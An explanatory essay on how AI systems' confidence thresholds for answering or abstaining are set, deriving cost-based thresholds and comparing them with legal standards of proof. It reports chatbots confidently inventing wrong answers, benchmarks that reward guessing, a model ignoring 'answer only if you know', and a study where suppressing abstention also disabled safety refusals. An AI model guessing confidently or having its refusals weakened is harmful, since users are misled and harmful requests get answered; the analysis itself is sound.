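# Who should set an AI system's confidence threshold for answering, and how

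## What an answering threshold is and where it is set

An answering threshold is the level of confidence above which an artificial intelligence (AI) system answers and below which it declines to. Chatbots, diagnostic classifiers and search assistants all produce candidate answers of uneven reliability, and the threshold determines which ones the user sees. The developer (the company that trains the model), the deployer (the organisation that builds the model into a service), the user and governments can all influence where it is set.

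Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and the system puts the chance that its candidate answer is correct at 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5, the user sees the answer, but if it is 0.9, the user sees "I don't know" and has to look elsewhere. Over ten questions like this one, the 0.5 setting gives the user about seven right answers and three wrong ones, often with nothing to mark which are which, while the 0.9 setting withholds all ten. A user who plans to check the answer anyway will probably prefer 0.5, but one about to print it in a contract probably won't.

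In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek this question in November 2025. None of the chatbots declined to answer. They gave three different expansions, all wrong, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and the name of an investment fund.

### Confidence, abstention, coverage and calibration

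Confidence is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer is correct. There is no single way to measure it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used two measures. They took the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, and they showed the model its own answer and had it pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The two measures correlated only modestly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 therefore means little unless whoever sets it says which measure it applies to.

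A system abstains when it gives no substantive answer because its confidence is too low. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, so its coverage was 48%. It got 22% of all the questions right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more correct answers than the newer model but nearly three times as many wrong ones.

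Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8, a well-calibrated system gets about 80 right. Kalai and colleagues draw an analogy with weather forecasting. On the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Without calibration a threshold loses its meaning. If a system's answers at 0.9 confidence turn out right only 60% of the time, a user who asked for 0.9 is really getting 0.6. (When calibration does hold, 0.9 is a floor and not an average, since the answers that clear it include some at 0.95 or 0.99.)

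For a threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones, confidence must tend to be higher for the right ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Similarly, if a system gave every answer the same confidence, all its answers would fall on the same side of any threshold.

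### Thresholds that nobody declared

A system can have a threshold even if no one has written down a number. A chatbot that always answers behaves as if its threshold were 0. One that sometimes answers and sometimes says "I don't know" has an implicit threshold that an experimenter can find.

Kumaran and colleagues tested when models abstain, using 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. They first gave each model four options and no way to abstain, and recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that specified no confidence threshold. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 0.77. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open-weight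 model from Google, was equally likely to do either at about 0.38.

The threshold was gradual, with each extra 0.1 of confidence lowering GPT-4o's chance of abstaining by around 12 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether confidence caused this behaviour by altering Gemma's internal activity. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it.

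The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The prompt urged care, falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A less cautious prompt would presumably have yielded lower numbers. The models are also well behind the current ones, and picking from four options is easier to study than open conversation. But the gap between 0.77 and 0.38 doesn't depend on any of this, because both models had identical instructions. A company that wrote that prompt and then switched from the model at 0.77 to the one at 0.38 would have roughly halved its threshold without noticing.

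A system's threshold can't be inferred from its wrong answers alone. The three bad expansions of PGGB could have come from systems with low thresholds, or from systems with high thresholds and badly inflated confidence. Raising the threshold helps in the first case, but in the second the confidence estimates need to be fixed.

### Who can fix the threshold, and where

Developers first set an answering threshold through the scoring they use to train models and choose between versions. Ordinary accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing can raise this score but never lower it, so the implied threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with a newer "net score", which subtracts a point for each error and so makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.5. A larger penalty for errors implies a higher threshold.

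Developers control their own training, but outsiders write many of the tests on which they compete. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its grading guide an "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer that contained invented facts. So the academics and companies that write benchmarks have some influence over the threshold, and they have mostly set it at 0, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. The strength of that influence is less clear, because the count shows what the tests reward but not how much of any given model's guessing comes from them.

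The paper proposes fixing this by stating in the prompt how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. The test author then chooses the threshold openly, and can set a different one for each question if necessary.

A developer can also write instructions for how its models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI has published such a document since 2024, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Kalai and colleagues point out that, for uncertainty, the document only ranks the outcomes, placing a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking rules out guessing however low the odds of being right, and it rules out never answering, but thresholds of 0.1 and 0.99 both satisfy it.

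OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that other parties may override. The distinction applies to thresholds because a developer has to decide both what the threshold is and whether anyone else may change it.

The next party that can set a threshold is the deployer, such as a pharmacy chain that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model. It can instruct the model, in a standing prompt that customers normally never see, to pass doubtful questions to a pharmacist. Or it can impose an external threshold, using software outside the model to withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes this pairing of a confidence estimate with a cut-off as the typical approach. *Abstaining machine learning* (Schuster, 2025), a philosophical study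 of classifiers, calls abstention "merged" when it forms part of what the classifier learns and "attached" when designers add it to an existing classifier, and an external threshold is attached in this sense.

An external filter works whether or not the model follows instructions. However, it needs a confidence score, which the developer's interface may not supply, and it can only withhold answers, not recover those that the model never gave. If a model already abstains whenever its confidence is under 0.77, an external cut-off of 0.5 on the same measure changes nothing. A deployer who wants the system to answer more often has to change the prompt, retrain the model or pick a different one.

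Users can also set a threshold by asking the system for its best guess or asking it to answer only if it is sure. Such a request usually applies to a single conversation, and Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely specify a confidence level. The system also may not follow the request. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

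Finally, a legislature or regulator could require a minimum threshold for a particular use, such as advice on drug doses. Courts and legislatures could also influence the threshold indirectly, by making deployers or developers pay for the harm that wrong answers cause and letting them choose the threshold themselves. Any rule that sets a specific threshold needs a way to check compliance. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates as the stated threshold varies, which an auditor could do from the model's answers alone.

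### Abstaining and refusing

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish epistemic abstention, where the model cannot answer reliably, from safety refusal, where answering would be unsafe. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is refusing rather than abstaining in the sense used here, and its confidence in the recipe might be 0.99. Raising or lowering the answering threshold ought to affect only epistemic abstention.

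Usage in the field is looser than this. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, and describe a system that checks whether the question is answerable, whether confidence is high enough, and whether the question and response are compatible with human values. The answering threshold belongs to the confidence check. Keeping it separate from the values check avoids a common confusion. People who complain that a chatbot is "too cautious" may be objecting to its content rules, its threshold or both.

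Abstention and safety refusal are less separate inside the models. When Lim and colleagues suppressed abstention by altering the internal activity of several small open-weight models, the models also began to answer harmful requests they would otherwise have declined. The experiment doesn't show that rewording a prompt would have the same effect, and an external threshold doesn't change the model. Still, anyone who lowers a threshold by modifying the model itself has good reason to retest its safety refusals afterwards.

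### The comparison with standards of proof

Courts have long used standards of proof, which set how convinced a court must be before it finds a fact proved. Common-law systems, especially in the United States, recognise three main ones. Most civil cases use preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not, a probability just over 0.5. Clear and convincing evidence is a considerably higher standard, which American courts require, for instance, before a state may commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Criminal convictions need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally decline to give that standard a number, but commentators often put it at about 0.9 or above.

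Legislatures and higher courts set these standards in advance for whole classes of case, and a judge or jury applies them to the evidence in a single case. Jurors can't lower the standard for theft to a preponderance because they distrust the defendant. AI could work the same way, with some person or body fixing a threshold for a class of questions and the system comparing its confidence with that threshold each time. But nobody tells jurors what number "reasonable doubt" stands for, so each jury supplies part of the standard itself, much as GPT-4o and Gemma supplied different thresholds under the same cautiously worded prompt.

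The comparison is weakest when confidence falls short. A court must still decide for one side, so a defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to meet its standard, and a civil claimant who fails to meet theirs gets nothing. An AI system can leave the question open. Schuster likens machine abstention to what philosophers call suspension of judgement, a neutral stance distinct from both belief and disbelief, which a juror may hold but a verdict can't express.

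Besides answering flatly or staying silent, a system can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question, all of which Kalai and colleagues list. A system unsure of a birthday can say "sometime in autumn" instead of wrongly saying "September 30", and one unsure what PGGB means can ask where the user came across it. Each option may need its own threshold, with a lower one for "possibly" than for a bare assertion. Many systems, unlike jurors, can also look things up, but if a search finds nothing useful, the system still has to choose between guessing and abstaining.

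How much a user loses when the system abstains depends on these alternatives. In one part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models that abstaining meant seeking the advice of an "oracle". When help that good is available for free, the user loses almost nothing even if the threshold is very high. A user with no expert to call and no time to search loses far more when the system doesn't answer.

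## Calculating a threshold from the costs of error and silence

Anyone who assigns values to a right answer, a wrong answer and silence can use a few lines of algebra to calculate an answering threshold, but agreeing on those values is much harder.

### Deriving the rule

Let a correct answer be worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. A system that answers with calibrated confidence p gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. On average, answering is therefore worth

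p − (1 − p)L

and it beats silence when this comes to more than 0. Gathering the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so the threshold is

t = L/(1 + L)

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. An L of 3 gives 0.75, and an L of 9 gives 0.9.

The formula can be rearranged as L = t/(1 − t) to find the error penalty that a threshold implies. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper on how much data a model needs to learn when to abstain, scores errors this way and gives 0.75 and 0.9 as thresholds that evaluations use. Calculating the penalty is a good check on a threshold that someone has proposed by instinct. One error cancels nine right answers at a threshold of 0.9 and ninety-nine at 0.99, a difference that is easy to underestimate when comparing only the thresholds.

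Kalai and colleagues point out that a reward for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. The threshold is the score for abstaining on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves the threshold at 0.75.

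### Adding the cost of silence

Silence usually costs the user something, if only the time to look elsewhere. If C is the cost of abstaining, the system should answer when p − (1 − p)L > −C, and the threshold becomes

t = (L − C)/(1 + L)

Suppose L is 19 for a question about whether two medicines are safe together. If the user can phone a pharmacist for free, C is about 0 and the threshold is 0.95. If finding a pharmacist uses up half the value of a right answer, C is 0.5 and the threshold falls only slightly, to 0.925. If the user has nobody to ask and must decide tonight, C might be 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.70. Once C reaches L, silence is at least as bad as a wrong answer, so the system should always give its best guess.

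A threshold alone isn't enough to work out the costs behind it. An L of about 2.3 with no cost for abstaining also gives 0.70, so two companies could use the same threshold while disagreeing about how bad errors are. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, finds that this redundancy applies generally to classifiers that can abstain. Hu also notes that error costs can often be suggested based on the application, but the costs of abstaining are generally unknown.

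The formula assumes that every wrong answer to a question is equally bad, which is often false. Wrongly calling two medicines safe is worse than wrongly calling them unsafe. Hu's more general version allows a separate threshold for each answer. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a referral to a pharmacist, 50 for a false "safe" and 5 for a false "unsafe". The system should say "safe" only when its confidence in that answer is above 0.98 (1 − 1/50), but it can say "unsafe" when its confidence is above 0.8 (1 − 1/5).

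### Chow's rule and Kaplan's verdicts

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the reject rule to a 1970 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied pattern recognition. Chow assumed that an error carries a greater loss than a rejection, and a rejection a greater loss than a correct classification. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and some fraction r for a rejection. If a classification has probability p of being correct, its expected loss is 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − p is greater than r. Its confidence threshold is therefore 1 − r. If the loss from a rejection is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.9.

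Two years earlier the law professor John Kaplan had applied the same reasoning to verdicts, in an article called "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". A court can convict an innocent person, at a cost Kaplan called Di, or acquit a guilty one, at a cost of Dg. If the probability of guilt is P, acquitting has an expected cost of P × Dg and convicting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × Di. The court should convict when acquitting would cost more, which the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* solve as

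P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

Kaplan's expression is equivalent to the AI rule, since replacing Di/Dg with L gives L/(1 + L). Withholding a right answer corresponds to acquitting a guilty defendant, and giving a wrong answer corresponds to convicting an innocent one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the civil standard of a preponderance of the evidence. Kaplan also used the formula to explain why American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some civil cases with more at stake, such as those involving fraud.

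"Ten to one" can mean two different thresholds. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Kaplan's threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, Chow's threshold is 0.9. Chow measured both losses relative to a correct classification. On that baseline, silence loses 1 and an error loses 1 + L, so a ratio of ten means that L is 9. The two thresholds are close at ten to one, but at two to one Kaplan's is 0.67 and Chow's is 0.5.

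### A thousand questions

Suppose a system with calibrated confidence faces 1,000 questions. Its confidence is 0.97 on 400 of them, 0.85 on 300, 0.65 on 200 and 0.35 on 100. It scores 1 point for each right answer, loses L points for each wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
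| 0 (answer all) | 1,000 | 808 | 192 | 0 | 616 | 232 | −920 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 773 | 127 | 35 | 646 | 392 | −370 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 643 | 57 | 165 | 586 | 472 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 388 | 12 | 420 | 376 | 352 | 280 |

In each of the last three columns, the best score is at the threshold the formula gives: 646 at 0.5, 472 at 0.75 and 280 at 0.9. A system that answers everything is 81% accurate, but at an L of 9 it does far more harm than a system that is switched off, which would score 0.

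Getting L slightly wrong does little harm. Any L from about 6 to 32 puts the threshold between 0.85 and 0.97, and the system then answers the same 400 questions. Real confidence scores are less clustered, so a small error in L may change which questions the system answers. But those questions are close to the threshold, where answering and abstaining are worth nearly the same, so misplacing a few of them matters little.

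Bad calibration can do much more damage. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the formula on models that could act on a request automatically or send it to a human reviewer. A wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, so the threshold was 0.9. With a well-calibrated model called Jev, this threshold cost 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to minimise cost on past data. With a badly calibrated model called Laya, it cost 0.99, barely less than the cost of 1 for sending every request to a reviewer. Rescaling Laya's confidence scores, a standard correction, lowered the cost only to 0.79.

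Fitting a threshold to past results, the obvious alternative when nobody trusts the confidence scores, works poorly when errors have a very high cost. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* also tested a cost ratio of 100 to 1, for which the formula gives a threshold of 0.99. Few errors occur above a threshold that high, so the fitted threshold depended on a handful of cases. For a version of Laya with extra training, the fitted threshold led to a cost of 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold. The formula wasn't safe either, because for another version, answers with confidence above 0.99 were less than 99% accurate in 29% of the random splits of the data.

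### A cost ratio is not a ratio of errors

When L is 9, the best threshold in the table is 0.9. At that threshold, the system gives 12 wrong answers and withholds 420 that would have been right, or 35 for every wrong answer it gives. A manager who believed an error was nine times as bad as a missed answer might conclude from these figures that the system was about four times too cautious.

The manager would be mistaken, because the penalty sets the ratio of right answers withheld to errors prevented only at the threshold, not in total. Of ten questions at a confidence of exactly 0.9, nine answers would be right and one wrong, so withholding all ten loses nine right answers and prevents one error. With an L of 9, the loss equals the gain. Further from the threshold they are unequal, and the totals depend on how many questions fall at each confidence level. If the manager lowered the threshold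 to 0.75 to correct the imbalance, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1, but the score would fall from 280 to 130.

DeKay (1996) makes this argument about courts in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many later writers put his ten into the formula, got 10/11, and concluded that jurors should convict when they are at least 91% certain. DeKay replies that a 91% standard can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, because the ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty.

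Perfectly calibrated jurors might hear the cases of 1,000 defendants and be 92% sure of guilt in 950 cases and 60% sure in the other 50. Under a 91% standard, they convict the 950, of whom 76 are innocent, and acquit the 50, of whom 30 are guilty. They have correctly applied the standard that people derived from Blackstone, yet they have convicted more than twice as many innocent people as they have acquitted guilty ones.

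DeKay attributes the problem to the wish for a particular error ratio and does not object to probabilistic thresholds themselves. A higher threshold does raise the number of right answers withheld relative to wrong answers given, as it does down the rows of the table. DeKay defends Justice John Marshall Harlan on this ground. Harlan, citing Kaplan in a 1970 US Supreme Court case, claimed only that a lower standard of proof would mean fewer wrongful acquittals and more wrongful convictions. He based the choice of standard on the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, meaning their relative costs.

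Blackstone's ten can also be read as a cost. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, treat such pronouncements by judges as estimates of how much worse one error is than the other, and on that reading the step to 91% is valid. They can accept all of DeKay's arithmetic, since the disagreement is about what the judges meant. However, the number a judge picks makes a large practical difference. Quantitative Jurisprudence's *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence* reports a survey of American courts in which the preferred ratio ran from 1 in Florida to 100 in Oklahoma. Read as costs, those figures would put the standard for a criminal conviction at 50% in Florida and 99% in Oklahoma. The courts seem more likely to have been expressing a principle than to have differed that much about the harm of convicting an innocent person.

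A similar problem arises when a company sets a target error rate, such as "no more than 5% of answers wrong", without considering the costs of error and silence. The target is easy to explain, and engineers can choose a threshold to meet it. But if a system has a confidence of 0.99 on 950 questions and 0.3 on another 50, it can answer all of them and be wrong only about 4.5% of the time. It meets the target even though most of its answers to those 50 questions are wrong.

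On harder questions, the same target can require a system to abstain much more often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions it must abstain on as (m − a)/(1 − a), where m is the share of all questions it would get wrong and a is the target error rate. For the 1,000 questions in the table, m is 0.192, so a 5% target requires abstaining on at least 15%. Reaching that minimum would require confidence scores that perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones. With the scores in the table, a system using a single threshold has to abstain on 60% of the questions, because also answering the group at 0.85 would raise the error rate to about 8%.

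### Finding out what the costs are

When there are only three outcomes, whoever sets the threshold can find it without arithmetic by asking the person who will rely on the system whether they would prefer no answer or an answer with an 80% chance of being right. The questioner then raises or lowers the figure until the person has no preference, and that figure is the person's threshold.

*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) describes the same procedure for a juror, who has four outcomes to value. In its example, the juror assigns 1 to convicting the guilty, 2/3 to acquitting the innocent, 1/2 to acquitting the guilty, and 0 to convicting the innocent. None of these numbers looks strange by itself, but together they imply that the juror should convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57%, which few people would call proof beyond reasonable doubt.

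Real people are inconsistent in a similar way. *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* (Connolly, 1987) reports that the standard of proof people endorse differs significantly depending on whether they name a level of certainty or put values on the four trial outcomes. Connolly thinks this happens because people are unclear about which error is more serious, not because of the methods of asking. A company that surveyed its users about L could therefore get a precise number that the same users would reject if they saw the threshold it produced.

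People may find it easier to choose between sets of results than to put a value on each outcome. Tribe sketches a method in which a rulemaker works out which combinations of outcomes are achievable and then picks the one they like best. In the 1,000-question table, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 adds 255 right answers and 45 wrong ones, or 5.7 right answers for each wrong one. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, or 1.9 for each. Someone who accepts the first change and rejects the second has an error penalty, L, between 1.9 and 5.7, even if they have never assigned one. This method works only if someone has already measured the system on questions like those it will face.

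#### UtilityBench

None of these methods is practical when every question needs its own penalty. For *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce penalties at scale by having language models judge the harm. The benchmark, released in October 2026, has 15,000 items. Half are answerable questions from 17 existing datasets, on subjects including medicine, law, coding and general knowledge. The other half are questions a model should abstain from answering because they lack necessary information or rest on a false premise.

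The judges compared items rather than scoring them individually. From each set of four, they picked the item where a wrong answer would have the worst consequences and the one where it would have the mildest, assuming that "an ordinary adult" relied on that answer. Two models judged each set, and others also judged it when the first two disagreed. A statistical model then combined the choices from about 18,750 sets into a single scale, on which items that judges more often picked as worse get higher penalties.

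Comparisons like these can show roughly how many times worse one error is than another, but not how bad either is relative to the benefit of a right answer. Lei and colleagues had to set that scale themselves. They chose a median L of 2, citing psychological research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains. The penalties then ranged from 0.07 to 105. A median of 4 would have doubled them all without contradicting any of the judgements.

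For the cost of abstaining, they imagine that each user the system needlessly turns away goes on to customer support or another service with limited capacity. C is then the value of one more place in the queue. Take the 1,000 questions again, with an L of 9 and a support desk that can handle only 400 referrals. Without that limit, the system would abstain on 600 questions, so it now has to answer 200 of the questions at 0.85, losing an average of 0.5 on each (0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5). One more referral would avoid one such loss, so C is 0.5. A deployer that knows its staffing could estimate C this way, though the calculation covers the burden on the support desk and leaves out the user's wait.

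Lei and colleagues set C at 2 in their main results. An answerable question with the median penalty then has a threshold of (2 − 2)/(1 + 2), or 0, so a model should answer it no matter how unsure it is. With no penalty for abstaining (C = 0), the threshold would be 0.67. For the most harmful items, setting C at 2 lowers the threshold only slightly, from 0.99 to about 0.97.

The researchers compared 20 models on UtilityAUC, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit to models that avoid serious errors. More accurate models didn't reliably score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and scored 0.730, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and had the highest score, 0.823. Sol did better in subjects where errors were minor and lost more where they were serious. It also abstained on only 62% of the questions that called for abstention,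 compared with 92% for Gemini. The older GPT-5 scored 0.735, slightly above Sol, despite being 14 percentage points less accurate, but the difference in their scores is too small to carry much weight.

Half of the benchmark rewards abstaining, and few services receive such a mix of questions, so a cautious model has an advantage here that it might not keep elsewhere. Whoever picks C also influences the ranking, which stayed fairly stable for values between 0.5 and 4, began to change noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 upwards, where models that attempt more questions gain. The safest conclusion is that accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the better model when some errors are more serious than others.

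#### Whose losses the judges measure

To check the judges, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of comparison on 1,500 of the items. The correlation between the students' ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores within each source 9,999 times, no shuffle matched the real correlation. The models and students therefore also tended to agree about individual questions of the same type, so easy contrasts between whole categories, such as medicine against trivia, can't fully explain the correlation.

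The agreement is only about order, so it doesn't support the median of 2 or a C of 2, which the students weren't judging. The students and the models were also imagining the same person, an ordinary adult who believes the answer and acts on it. A nurse who double-checks every dose would lose less from an error than that adult, and a patient may fear a missed diagnosis far more than a graduate student supposes. The adult's losses also leave out the deployer's legal bills and damage to the developer's reputation, which a company would probably notice first.

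So the judges measure the harm that educated outsiders, human or AI, expect a typical stranger to suffer. That may be good enough for comparing models on a public test, but a particular service would need to know who its users are and what they do with the answers. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the harms of error and silence both vary in real applications.

### Tribe's objections to the numbers

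Tribe was criticizing Kaplan and another legal scholar, Alan Cullison, who had proposed much the same model. He objected that the model leaves out how an error came about. Lynching an innocent man is worse than convicting him after a fair trial, although he suffers in both cases. Tribe also argued that convicting an innocent person is worse when their guilt seemed barely more likely than not than when it seemed nearly certain. Wrong answers from an AI system can differ in the same way, since a user may forgive an error that any expert would have made but resent a reckless guess.

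Tribe concluded from this that if the cost of an error changes with the probability of guilt, the simple formula becomes a quadratic equation. Quadratics can have two solutions, so there might be no single threshold above which conviction is always right.

DeKay's reply is decisive for the case Tribe described. Convicting is clearly worse than acquitting at a probability of 0 and clearly better at a probability of 1. The difference in value between them is a quadratic function of the probability, and a quadratic's graph has only one bend, so it must cross zero exactly once in between. In an AI example, if the penalty falls from 12 for a wild guess to 6 for a near-certainty, then L = 12 − 6p and answering is worth −6p² + 19p − 12. This equals zero at about 0.87 and again at about 2.3, which is not a possible probability, so the threshold is about 0.87. DeKay assumes, as Tribe did, that costs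 change linearly with probability. With more irregular costs, there could be several crossings.

Tribe's other criticisms don't depend on the algebra. He thought it dangerous for jurors to set the standard while deciding the case, because their hope that the accused was guilty could affect both their reading of the evidence and the values they chose. He thought a legislature should set it for the whole system and consider how it would affect crime and the fear of false conviction, effects that Kaplan's four values leave out. AI thresholds have such effects too. If a system almost never abstains, its users may stop checking its answers, and then each error does more harm than it did when someone estimated L.

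Tribe's deepest objection was to stating the tolerated error at all. A jury that convicts while announcing a 1-in-20 chance of innocence tells the defendant that it would rather run that risk than ask for better proof. He accepted that any court will sometimes convict innocent people, but he saw a great difference between trying to avoid every mistake and aiming at a set rate of mistakes. If a community decided that it preferred convicting 800 guilty people and 12 innocent ones to convicting 500 guilty and 6 innocent, Tribe thought it could hardly keep claiming that it never deliberately sacrifices the innocent for social gain.

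Tribe's argument is weaker for chatbots than for courts. He limited it to criminal cases, and perhaps only to serious ones, because a conviction is an act of public condemnation, whereas a wrong answer about a film's release date doesn't condemn anyone. The argument applies better when officials use a system's answers against people, for example to decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud. Even then, the system would still have a threshold if nobody stated it, as GPT-4o does at 0.77. Jurors can also sincerely try to be certain, while a designer who sets a cut-off of 0.9 knows that about one in ten of the answers just above it will be wrong.

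His more practical worry was that people who calculate give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. A rulemaker can measure the crime rate far more easily than the insecurity of people who fear a false conviction, and so may neglect the insecurity. An AI company can likewise count abstentions and cancelled subscriptions every day, while many users harmed by a wrong answer will never report it or even find out. Its estimate of C would then rest on better evidence than its estimate of L, and if it counted only the errors it heard about, it would set its threshold too low.

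Tribe also noted that the people with the most influence over a rulemaker may be those whose wealth or status protects them from false conviction. They can tolerate a higher rate of false convictions, and he saw this as a possible reason to leave jurors, who are more at risk, some discretion over the standard of proof.

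## Whether the threshold should rise with the stakes

High stakes can make failing to answer more harmful, as well as answering wrongly. An AI system may then need a lower confidence threshold, although people often say it should be surer of itself before it answers a high-stakes question, and this sounds obviously right for a question about drug doses.

### Scale and ratio

If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and not answering scores 0, the threshold is 0.75. If every score is multiplied by 100, a right answer gains 100 points and a wrong one loses 300, but the threshold is 300/400, which is still 0.75. At a confidence of 0.8, answering gains an average of 0.2 points in the small case and 20 in the large one. Far more depends on the large decision, but answering is the best choice in both cases.

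Lawyers usually defend the demanding standard of proof in criminal trials by saying that so much is at stake in a conviction. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, replies that high stakes also make it worse to acquit a guilty person, and that raising the stakes on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them.

The threshold moves only when the payoffs change relative to each other. If a right answer is still worth 100 but a wrong one now costs 900, the threshold rises to 0.9. If a wrong answer still costs 300 but a right one is now worth 900, it falls to 0.25. Both changes raise the stakes, so calling a question "high-stakes" doesn't settle whether the threshold should go up or down.

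### A pharmacy counter and a mountainside

The advice does have something behind it. Suppose a customer in a pharmacy asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. A right answer is worth 1,000 points and a wrong one costs 3,000. If the chatbot abstains, the customer asks the pharmacist, who is right 98% of the time, and the wait costs 5 points. Abstaining is then worth 0.98 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 3,000 − 5, or 915. Answering beats that only when the chatbot's confidence is above 3,915/4,000, or about 0.979. (Scoring silence at 0 would be wrong here, because abstaining leads the customer to a good answer. In the earlier notation, C is negative.)

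The chatbot should answer if it is more likely than the pharmacist to be right, so the threshold is the pharmacist's reliability, lowered very slightly to account for the wait.

Next the customer asks which shelf the throat sweets are on. A right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one −30, a hundredth of the figures for the medicines, but the wait is still worth −5. The threshold is now 0.855. An error is three times as bad as a right answer is good in both cases, so the thresholds differ only because of the wait, which matters a lot for throat sweets and hardly at all for dangerous medicines.

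I would expect many ordinary questions to work like this.

The time and effort of looking elsewhere usually don't grow with the stakes, so they matter less for more serious questions, and the threshold rises. But it stops rising once it reaches the reliability of whoever the user would ask instead.

A hiker's companion has collapsed on a mountainside where there is no signal and may be nobody else to ask. The hiker asks an assistant running on the phone which of two injectors in the first-aid kit to use. A right answer is again worth 1,000 and a wrong one −3,000. Doing nothing will probably be fatal, so silence is worth −2,500. The threshold is therefore (3,000 − 2,500)/4,000, or 0.125. If the assistant's confidence is 0.6, a threshold of 0.98 for all medical questions would keep it silent, even though answering has an expected value of −600, which is bad but much better than −2,500.

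These point values are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the penalty for silence were 2,000 points, the threshold would be 0.25. A good assistant would also tell the hiker how unsure it was. But no plausible adjustment brings the threshold on the mountainside close to the one in the pharmacy, although both questions are medical and an error is equally bad in each.

Kaplow argues that the legal standards look strange when compared with medical practice. Doctors weigh how much a treatment helps people who have the disease against how much it harms people who don't. Nobody would tell surgeons to operate whenever a disease is more likely than not, or to leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy patient an operation.

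### Why courts use more than one standard

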